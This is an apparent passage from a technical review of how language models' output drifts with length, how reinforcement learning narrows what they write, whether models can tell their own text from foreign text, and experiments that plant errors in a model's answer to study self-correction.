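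Both results are possible in theory. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that if some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, then enough data brings the model's distribution over whole texts close to the truth, and this guarantee doesn't weaken with length. If no setting does, next-token training can produce a model whose error grows with length, even when a much better setting exists. They prove that no loss built from separate per-token terms can avoid this in general. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) likewise attributes the errors people see in practice to factors such as architecture, data and optimization, rather than to next-token prediction itself.

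No network reproduces human writing exactly, so errors should grow somewhat with length. How much they grow depends on whether later text can repair earlier errors. A popular argument, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun made in 2023, assumes that each token has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong. A text of $n$ tokens is then entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is 37 per cent for $e = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors aren't independent in a network that can attend to its earlier output. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes that later tokens never undo an error, which is hard to reconcile with self-recovery.

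### Entropy drift

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured a model's uncertainty without an oracle. They compared its average surprisal on human text with its average entropy as it continued its own text. The two would be about equal if the model wrote text with the same statistics as its data. For GPT-2, surprisal was 3.17 nats and entropy was 4.11 nats. In perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next words, this is a rise from 23.7 to 61.2. The three other models they tested also showed a rise, the smallest from 28.1 to 34.7.

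In this drift, surprisal and entropy shift together relative to the surprisal of human text. The gap between them within a single text still averages zero on the model's own samples.

Braverman and colleagues also proved that accuracy on single tokens gives little protection. If a model with a vocabulary of $M$ tokens differs from the true distribution by an average of $\varepsilon$ nats per token over $T$ tokens, then, after a small correction that rules out probabilities near zero, the discrepancy can be as large as

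$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\ln M + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $M = 50{,}000$, the formula gives a worst case of about 4.8 nats, which is more than GPT-2's entropy. The measured drift of 0.95 nats is smaller but still substantial.

Those models were small by current standards. Cao and colleagues tested whether scale solves the problem, using four families of base models with 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose as the models' own text went on, while surprisal on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

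For prose, larger models drifted almost as much as smaller ones. The calibration error, meaning the average entropy on the model's text minus the average surprisal on human text, scaled with model size to the power of about −0.05. A model ten times as large would have an error only about 11 per cent smaller. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would cut the error by about half.

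### Rare tokens and derailment

Cao and colleagues explain this slow improvement with a deliberately simple model. A network is trained on $m$ tokens and stores how often each type of token appeared. It generates text by sampling from the tokens in its training data. If it produces a token that appeared only once in training, it samples from a distribution with higher entropy from then on.

Let $q$ be the chance of producing such a token at any step, $H_0$ the normal entropy and $C$ the increase after derailment. The average entropy at step $t$ is

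$$H_t = H_0 + \big(1-(1-q)^t\big)\,C \approx H_0 + q\,t\,C$$

The approximation holds while $qt$ is small. For example, if $q = 0.0005$ and $C = 2$ nats, about 18 per cent of texts have derailed by token 400, and the average entropy has risen by 0.36 nats. The average entropy can therefore rise smoothly even though each text derails suddenly.

The chance $q$ depends on how many rare tokens there are. In natural text, the frequency of the $i$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, and $q$ then shrinks as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the amount of training text. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and $q$ shrinks slowly, because more data keeps bringing in new rare words along with more examples of old ones. Cao and colleagues measured $\alpha$ for each dataset and compared the prediction with what they observed.

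| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The predictions correctly separate code from prose, which is encouraging for such a crude model. But three datasets is a small sample, and the derivation requires $\alpha$ above 1, so it doesn't strictly cover the Wikipedia articles. Real networks also do much more than count tokens. Cao and colleagues suppose that rare ideas and constructions act in real networks as rare tokens do in the model. They suspect that the newer families improve faster because developers finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text, but most of these developers haven't published the details.

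The account also assumes that a derailed text never recovers, but the Wikipedia model recovered even from scrambled prefixes. If a derailed text returns to normal with probability $r$ at each step, the share of derailed texts stops growing once it reaches $q/(q+r)$. If recovery takes 50 tokens on average, $r$ is 0.02, and with $q = 0.0005$ the share levels off at 2.4 per cent. Entropy would then level off too. In the experiments, the gap instead kept growing with the number of generated tokens, so recovery must often be slow or incomplete. Apparently a model can return to grammatical sentences fairly soon, while the derailed passage still makes the rest of the document harder to predict.

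A model's continuations can be poor at either very low or very high entropy, which an average over many texts doesn't show. Cao and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia continuations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by entropy. The lowest group contained long lists of tropical storms and apparent copies of training text, with entropies as low as 0.07 nats. The readable samples in the middle had entropies of about 2.5 nats. Those at the top, between 4.9 and 7.6 nats, were incoherent, and one was mostly stray symbols.

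Users rarely see such output because they rarely sample from an unmodified base model. Lowering the temperature reduces entropy, and so does instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests. Both also increase surprisal on human text, so the model gives lower probabilities to much of what people write. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy fell below the surprisal of human text, reversing the drift. Llama 3 was an exception, with a larger calibration error after tuning, but Cao and colleagues suspect they set up its tokenizer incorrectly. They also prove that a model could in principle be calibrated without increasing surprisal on human text, by making tokens less likely if they lead to high entropy later, though the procedure requires too much computation to use. Reinforcement learning can reduce entropy further.

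### Exposure bias in both directions

Exposure bias is a practical concern again in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". *DistillLens* (2026) evaluates students with a version of the excess-error measure from the GPT-2 experiment. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a student's divergence from its teacher on reference text with its divergence on its own text, and finds that the difference grows as the text gets longer.

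*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of exposure bias that can arise when a student model learns from a teacher. A student that learns from the teacher's reasoning is never trained on its own flawed reasoning, which is ordinary exposure bias. Developers can avoid this by having the student write and the teacher score each token. But the teacher must then make predictions after prefixes it would never have written, and its scores may be unreliable, a problem the paper calls reversed exposure bias.

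They measured both with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the student. On the teacher's text, the teacher gave the tokens higher probabilities than the student did. On the student's text, the student gave them higher probabilities. This looks like evidence that each model has a special relationship with its own writing, but mathematics alone accounts for it. If one model samples tokens from its distribution $p$, and another assigns them probabilities $q(v)$, the average difference in log probability is

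$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[\ln p(v) - \ln q(v)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \ge 0$$

On average, a model gives its own plain samples log probabilities at least as high as any other model gives them. A researcher with access to two models could use this to work out which of them wrote a long text. A model reading the text has only its own probabilities, so it can't make the comparison.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model's next-token predictions after its own reasoning and after the other model's increasingly diverged as the text got longer. This fits the idea that errors accumulate. However, two solutions to the same problem will drift apart in content, and therefore in their next tokens, even if the same model writes both. The natural baseline for this result is the divergence between two solutions by the same model.

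In their remedy, the student writes until the teacher's probability for a step falls below a threshold, and the teacher then continues from the last sound step. The training text keeps the student's faulty reasoning, adds a word such as "However" and ends with the teacher's correction. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student averaged 66.6 per cent on mathematics problems, compared with 59.4 for the best alternative in the main comparison. With gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, it scored 77.6, compared with 75.1. When they left the faulty reasoning out of the training text, the student's single-attempt accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 34.2 to 32.1 per cent.

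In this training, each answer has two writers, and the writer changes where an error is corrected. As with reinforcement learning, the student could learn to correct errors without recognizing who made them. To test these two abilities separately, researchers need to run experiments where they insert an error into a model's answer.

### Drift as a clue to the writer

Long samples from a base model can differ measurably from human text, and the network has access to that difference as it processes them. Suppose the entropy of GPT-2's predictions stays at about 4.1 nats over a long passage, when human text usually gives 3.2. A network that had learned how its own samples tend to drift could use this as evidence that it generated the passage.

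High entropy would be an unreliable sign that a model wrote a text. Samples from a single model ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 7 nats, and human documents also vary widely, so the entropy of one text is weak evidence of its source. The drift in entropy also takes hundreds of tokens to build up, so it can't help a model spot a single inserted word. Instruction tuning can also reverse the drift, so a model that had learned as a base model to associate high entropy with its own writing could be wrong about most of what it wrote as an assistant.

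The gap between surprisal and entropy might seem a better clue, because it is zero on average for a model's own samples. But pretraining pushes the same gap towards zero on human text. Imagine raising all the model's probabilities to a power $\beta$ and rescaling them to add up to 1, which sharpens or flattens every prediction at once. If $L(\beta)$ is the pretraining loss after this change, its slope at the model's current setting is

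$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=1} = \mathbb{E}[S] - \mathbb{E}[H]$$

where both averages are over the training corpus. If the slope weren't zero, a small change in $\beta$ would lower the loss, and the network can make such a change by scaling its final outputs. Braverman and colleagues use the same reasoning to calibrate probabilities of whole texts. A well-trained base model should therefore have almost no average gap on text like its training data, just as it has none on its own. Particular writers can still produce a gap, and so can other language models, but its absence doesn't distinguish the model's own samples from human text in general.

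None of these experiments tested whether a model uses any such clue to identify a source. The experiment by He and colleagues came closest. They changed who wrote the prefix and found almost no change in what followed over short stretches. Rising entropy counts as implicit recognition in the broad sense, but random words in a human prefix also disturbed the Wikipedia model's predictions, and that isn't recognition of a writer. To distinguish recognizing a writer from reacting to disfluent text, researchers need text that is as fluent as the model's own but comes from somewhere else, such as another language model.

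## How reinforcement learning narrows what a model writes

When a model spreads its probability over many continuations, almost any fluent sentence could be one of its own samples, so text from other writers is hard to detect. Reinforcement learning usually concentrates the probability on fewer continuations, so other writers' text tends to differ more clearly from what the model would have written. Training may or may not reward the model for using that difference.

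### One policy-gradient step

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a policy gradient. The weight that each sampled answer gets, its reward minus the group's average, is called its advantage $A$. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the update follows the gradient of the expected reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

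Without the advantage $A$, this would be the supervised fine-tuning update on the model's own answer. The update makes the sampled tokens more likely when $A$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

Take the model that continues "The cat slept on the" with "roof", "floor" or "stove", and a checker that accepts the first two words and rejects "stove". Ten samples contain seven roofs, two floors and one stove, so the average reward is 0.9. The network computes a score $z_a$ for each word, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p(a)=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The update changes each logit by the word's share of the samples, times its advantage, times a step size. With a step size of 5, which is large enough to make the effect visible, the result is:

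| Next word | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roof | 0.70 | +0.1 | +0.35 | 0.78 |
| floor | 0.20 | +0.1 | +0.10 | 0.17 |
| stove | 0.10 | −0.9 | −0.45 | 0.05 |

"Floor" became less likely even though it passed the check every time, because "roof" appeared more often in the samples and its logit rose more. Entropy fell from 0.80 to 0.65 nats. The next batch will probably contain "floor" less often, which would lower its probability further. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes the same compounding effect, in which each update uses samples from a policy that earlier updates have narrowed.

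Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for the change in entropy, which holds approximately for small steps of size $\eta$:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when training raises the logits of words the model already favours. In the cat example the covariance is 0.032, which predicts a fall of 0.16 nats, close to the actual 0.15. If the checker accepted only "stove", the same step would raise entropy from 0.80 to 0.96 nats. So a policy gradient can narrow or widen what a model writes. It narrows it when the model's most likely answers are also its best, which Cui and colleagues found was usually the case. In a training run of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger for easy problems than for hard ones.

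The formula treats the logits at each prefix as independent. In a real network, all prefixes share the same parameters, so changing the logits at one prefix also affects those at the others.

### Entropy during training

Researchers first measured the narrowing carefully in models that learned from human preferences. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the reward comes from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and compared their wording, meaning and logical content.

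RLHF made the answers to a given input much less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. It also reduced the variety between answers to different inputs, though by less. Variety fell even though training penalized the model for moving away from the fine-tuned model. However, the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input.

With verifiable rewards, the narrowing can be fast. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They did nothing to hold entropy up, and it fell almost to zero. On average, 73 per cent of the loss in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. The accuracy $R$ followed the entropy closely:

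$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its maximum, $b-a$. When fitted to only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

The law's good fit doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy, since both change as training goes on. When the same researchers artificially kept entropy higher, accuracy improved, and they found no relationship between the level of entropy and performance. They also say that the law isn't universal, since other teams saw different patterns with other models or with off-policy data.

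Reinforcement learning also narrows a model's predictions on text it didn't write. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy on the prompts falls along with entropy on the responses, and falls faster for prompts like those in training. Low entropy alone therefore can't show that a model is processing its own text. The paper also finds that models whose entropy collapses more severely are worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy less closely.

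### Narrowing from random rewards

Some of the narrowing doesn't depend on which answers are right. Developers often update the model several times on each batch of samples, so it drifts from the version that generated them. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, limits this drift by clipping. For each token, it computes the ratio of the current probability to the probability when the token was sampled. It stops pushing a token's probability up in an answer with a positive advantage once the ratio passes an upper limit, typically 1.2, and stops pushing it down in an answer with a negative advantage once the ratio drops below a lower limit, typically 0.8.

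The upper limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.95 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to be 1.14, while a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that ratio at 0.012. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by holding back the probabilities of rare tokens while those of common tokens keep rising. The lower limit stops the probabilities of rare tokens from falling further, which raises entropy.

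*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves both effects for a simplified model whose distribution has one dominant token. It also compares copies of Qwen2.5-3B that differed only in how a single update was clipped. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016 nats, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005 nats.

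One of their experiments assigned rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were good. With the usual clipping limits, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. It stayed roughly constant in a network with random initial weights, whose predictions are nearly uniform, so the effect depends on the peaked distributions that pretraining produces. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports that clipping affects entropy in ways that can't be predicted from the relation between reward and probability.

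Both clipping and rewarding correct answers narrow what a model writes. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones.

They also found that as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on school mathematics problems, the share of positions where one token had a probability of at least 0.99 rose from 63 to 86 per cent. At such a position, any other token has a surprisal of at least 4.6 nats, so replacing a word there will almost always leave a clear trace in the model's probabilities.

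### What the model stops writing

A narrowed model may lose correct answers as well as wrong ones. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. On a test of two problems, for example, a base model might solve the first in 10 per cent of its attempts and the second in 2 per cent, while a trained model solves the first in 60 per cent and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 30 per cent on average and the base model 6 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

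Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell steadily. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Raising the sampling temperature flattens a model's probabilities, but raising the trained model's until its entropy matched the base model's helped only slightly. The training had therefore changed which answers the model could reach.

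Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training finds only solutions the base model could already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this, arguing that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. Park and colleagues found that removing the upper clipping limit raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5 to 58.5 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy per attempt. They compared two training settings, with three runs of each, so the result shows that some of the loss is avoidable but not that the model surpassed its base.

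In another experiment, which bears more directly on recognition, Yue's team took 16 answers from a base model and 16 from its trained version to each of two competition problems, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's answers were about as predictable as the most predictable of the base model's own. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the trained model's text wouldn't be surprising under the base model. If anything, it would be too predictable to be a typical sample from the base model, as 100 heads in a row would be for the biased coin.

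### Supervised fine-tuning narrows too

In a full post-training pipeline, reinforcement learning may cause only a small part of the narrowing. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. Think and Instruct went through all three stages of post-training, while RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

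| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. Think lost most of its variety when it learned from the reasoning traces of two other models, and reinforcement learning restored a little of it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to Instruct's broader set of training sources. So a model's writing can become less varied when it imitates a few other models, even if it never trains on its own samples.

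RL-Zero's 93 per cent and the collapse that Cui and colleagues saw when they also started from base models can both hold, because the two teams measured different things. Token entropy can fall sharply on the training problems while whole answers still differ in meaning on other tasks. The RL-Zero models may also have changed less. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think.

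Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos's team repeated the measurement on correct answers only. For mathematics, 57 to 64 per cent of the loss remained, but for one set of programming problems less than 10 per cent did. Diversity therefore falls both because the model makes fewer mistakes and because its correct answers vary less.

### Keeping entropy up

The traditional way to keep a policy varied is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. When Cui and colleagues tried this, small bonuses had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and an intermediate one kept it steady without improving accuracy. A penalty for diverging from the starting model also stabilized entropy but made the model less accurate.

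Restricting updates on a small group of tokens worked better. In the first training step, the covariance term averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02 per cent. One method, Clip-Cov, leaves a few of these high-covariance tokens out of the update. Another, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to their probabilities. Both methods affect at most a few tokens in a thousand. Compared with ordinary training, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2.

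*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes a method that sets a lower bound on entropy when there are few training problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reports that another remedy, Clip-Cov, slowed the collapse but didn't always prevent it, and that low entropy accompanied productive learning in some runs. How narrow a finished model is therefore depends on its developers' choices, which many developers don't publish.

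### Why foreign tokens stand out

A calculation with a two-token vocabulary shows how narrowing changes the evidence. A model gives the second token probability $p$ at every position, and a foreign source uses it with probability $q$. An ideal observer who knows $p$ and $q$ counts how often the second token appears among $n$ tokens.

If the model wrote the text, the count will be about $np$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. If the foreign source wrote it, the count will be about $nq$. The two averages are two standard deviations apart when

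$$n\,|q-p| = 2\sqrt{np(1-p)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{4p(1-p)}{(q-p)^2}$$

The table gives the number of tokens for three cases, along with the average gap between surprisal and entropy that the foreign text would produce.

| Model | Foreign source | Tokens needed | Surprisal minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, $p=0.35$ | $q=0.30$ | 364 | −0.03 nats |
| Narrowed, $p=0.10$ | $q=0.30$ | 9 | 0.44 nats |
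| Narrowed, $p=0.10$ | Similarly narrowed, $q=0.12$ | 900 | 0.04 nats |

Narrowing cuts the number from 364 to 9 for two reasons. The model's habits have moved further from the source's, which alone would cut it to 23. The model's own text also varies less, so the same difference is easier to detect.

Two standard deviations is a loose threshold. Suppose an observer sees nine tokens and calls the text foreign if the second token appears at least three times. The observer would mistake the model's own text for foreign text 5 per cent of the time and miss foreign text 46 per cent of the time. More tokens would reduce both errors.

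The third case matters most for comparisons between assistants. If two models have narrowed towards the same habits, perhaps because they learned from the same teachers, each will detect the other's text poorly. Narrowing can even make detection harder. To detect a source with $q=0.05$, the broad model needs about 10 tokens and the narrowed one needs 144, because training has moved the model towards that source. Training makes foreign tokens stand out more only if it moves the model away from the habits of whoever wrote them.

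In real text, there are thousands of possible tokens, and their probabilities change at every position. Many words give almost no evidence about the text's source, but a single word can be decisive if the model was nearly certain of a different one.

All of these figures measure the evidence available to an ideal observer, not what a model does with it. The network computes $p$ as it processes the text, but it isn't given $q$ and may never compare the tokens in its prefix with its earlier predictions. A narrowed model could predict confidently after any fluent answer, whoever wrote it. G. and Lindsey find that entropy falls most on a model's own text in the assistant's turn, but narrowing alone wouldn't guarantee this pattern.

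### Nothing to contrast with

Training could still teach a model to use the evidence if doing so increased reward. But in plain single-turn reinforcement learning, the model generates every response token itself, so it has no foreign tokens to compare with its own. A model that treated everything in the assistant's turn as its own would be right throughout training and wrong only when someone later inserted text there. This argument is an inference from the form of the update, not an experimental result, and does not appear in any of the papers on entropy.

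The slight staleness of the samples doesn't provide the missing contrast. A token at the upper clipping limit might have had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it and have 0.12 now. By the two-token formula, an ideal observer would need 1,056 such tokens to tell the older version of the model from the current one, and the reward doesn't depend on telling them apart.

The contrast would exist if training put foreign text at the start of the model's answers. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, PrefixRL, for problems the model almost never solves. On such problems every sampled answer fails, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing.

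PrefixRL samples from the starting model until it gets a correct solution. It then adds the opening of that solution to the problem, and the model in training samples the rest. The update leaves out the prefix, so the reward affects only the tokens that the model has just sampled. Training also includes the original problems without a prefix. PrefixRL needed half the computation to reach the same training reward as supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. It also improved accuracy on the original problems, even when training used only the versions with prefixes.

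Knowing the source of a passage could help here, because the added opening comes from a correct solution, while the model's own first ideas on a hard problem are usually wrong. As in the two-box game, the foreign opening carries information about the answer that the model's own guess lacks. A model that could tell the two apart should trust the opening over its own ideas. This too is an inference, because Setlur and colleagues measured accuracy, not recognition.

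The incentive may also be weak. If the prefix is in the user's message, its position already identifies it. If it is in the assistant's turn, its style may barely stand out, because it is a sample from the starting model, chosen because it led to a correct answer. It becomes more distinctive only as training changes the model. The method also worked when a Qwen model supplied the prefixes for a Llama model, where the difference in style should be larger from the start. A model could also gain simply by judging each prefix on its merits. In controlled experiments, models trained with PrefixRL were better at abandoning a poor strategy than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the prefix contained that strategy.

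When a model is trained as an agent, using software tools over many steps, its prefix contains both the commands it wrote and the output that programs returned. The output usually arrives under its own header, so the model can learn to treat it differently by using the header alone. It gets no practice at noticing an unlabelled sentence from another source in its own turn. An exception might be a tool that returns text the model wrote earlier, such as a saved file, because the header marks the text as tool output but the style is the model's own.

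A model may recognize its own text even without an incentive to do so, because networks can acquire differences that training didn't reward. In OLMo 3, G. and Lindsey find a difference between a model's own text and other models' text after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

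## Mistakes planted in a model's own answer

Suppose a model is working out 17 + 25 and an editor inserts "43" into its answer. The number is wrong, and it is also foreign, because the model would almost certainly have written "42". If the model then corrects it, it may have detected the arithmetic error, as it could in anyone's sum. Or it may have detected that "43" isn't what it would have written, which could also happen with a foreign token that is correct. Neither is enough to produce a correction, because the model must also contradict text already in its own turn.

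*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) makes a related distinction between detecting, locating and correcting an error, and treats these as abilities that researchers can measure separately. Most experiments with planted errors measure only whether the later text is right. Their main purpose was to study reliability, so they provide only indirect evidence about recognition.

### Running totals

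In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that is hard only because it is long. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. A turn counts as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong.

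Nearly all the models managed the first turn. But the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, a 32-billion-parameter model, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the conversation went on. This could be because long histories are hard to process or because earlier mistakes lead to new ones. To separate the two effects, Sinha's team replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. After a history with no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. When the history was just as long but contained more errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. The team calls this effect of earlier errors the self-conditioning effect.

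Larger models did better with long histories but were no better at handling errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of errors in it rose.

A good predictor of text would behave this way. Suppose one writer in ten is careless and gets half their sums wrong, while the others get 1 per cent wrong. A reader who knows nothing about the writer should expect a 5.9 per cent chance that the first sum is wrong. After seeing one wrong sum, the reader should think there is an 85 per cent chance that the writer is careless and a 43 per cent chance that the next sum is wrong. Sinha and colleagues similarly explain this behaviour as the result of models learning to produce the most likely continuation of their context.

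As in the two-box game, the model treats text in its own turns as evidence about the writer, although here the writer is supposed to be the model itself. A model that recognized that it hadn't written the wrong totals could have disregarded them. The decline suggests that these models either didn't recognize this or didn't use the information. But the experiment didn't include histories with the same share of the model's own errors, so it can't show whether planted errors do more or less harm than the model's own.

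By contrast, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The chat software also deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons anew each turn, and the reasoning they inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers.

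The second reason would require no recognition, and other results make it plausible. Deleting all but the most recent turns also helped non-thinking models. Asking models to check their previous total didn't reliably help, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning didn't protect the Gemma 3 models.

Some evidence is less favourable to reasoning models. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that a statement is less likely to be correct when a larger share of the earlier statements in the answer are wrong, for reasoning models as well as instruction-tuned ones. The pattern was weaker for code and stronger for one kind of matrix product. This correlation doesn't show that early mistakes cause later ones, because a hard problem can cause both.

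### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared a planted error in the model's answer with the same error in the user's message. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the assistant's turn already contains "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and that answer. The model then continues, and another model checks whether it reaches the correct result. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

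$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

On one-step questions like this, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7 per cent when it was in its own answer, a blind spot of 57 per cent. Across three sets of questions, the average blind spot was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 64.5 per cent for 14 open models without reasoning training. The next table gives the open models' average accuracy, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's answer.

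| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's answer | Error in model's answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. When the error was in the model's own answer, Llama 4 Scout solved 97.6 per cent of the one-step questions, while Qwen3-14B with thinking turned off solved 0.4 per cent.

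The models clearly had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. The error was foreign in both versions and only its place in the conversation changed, so the blind spot isn't a difference between a model's own text and foreign text. If models had recognized the planted answer as foreign and distrusted it for that reason, the blind spot should have been small.

Part of the gap may arise because a model has to reply after an error in the user's message but can stop after one in its own turn. After "The answer is 3.", the most likely next token may be the one that ends the turn, and in Tsui's example the model does stop there. The design can't separate the effect of a text's label from the effect of its position, so Tsui limits the claim to conversational role and doesn't extend it to authorship.

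Tsui computed the average difference between the model's internal states with the error in its own answer and with the error in the user's message, measured at the last token of the error. Subtracting this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own answer raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent. It scored 65.2 per cent with the error in the user's message. A random change of the same size had no effect. The network therefore uses information about whose turn the text is in, but the chat header can provide that information regardless of who wrote the text.

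### What "Wait" changes

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, without further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. In ordinary text an objection often follows these words, so continuing the text well requires finding something to object to. The added word also keeps the model from ending its turn. In the two models Tsui examined, "Wait" hardly moved the internal states along the direction that separates the user and assistant roles, so it doesn't seem to work by making the answer look like the user's.

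*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports a similar result for four open models that wrote out their reasoning step by step. The experimenters steered the models away from errors by inserting expressions of uncertainty, but the models' own monitoring during writing usually failed. Even when told where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40 per cent of the problems, so unwillingness to revise isn't the only obstacle.

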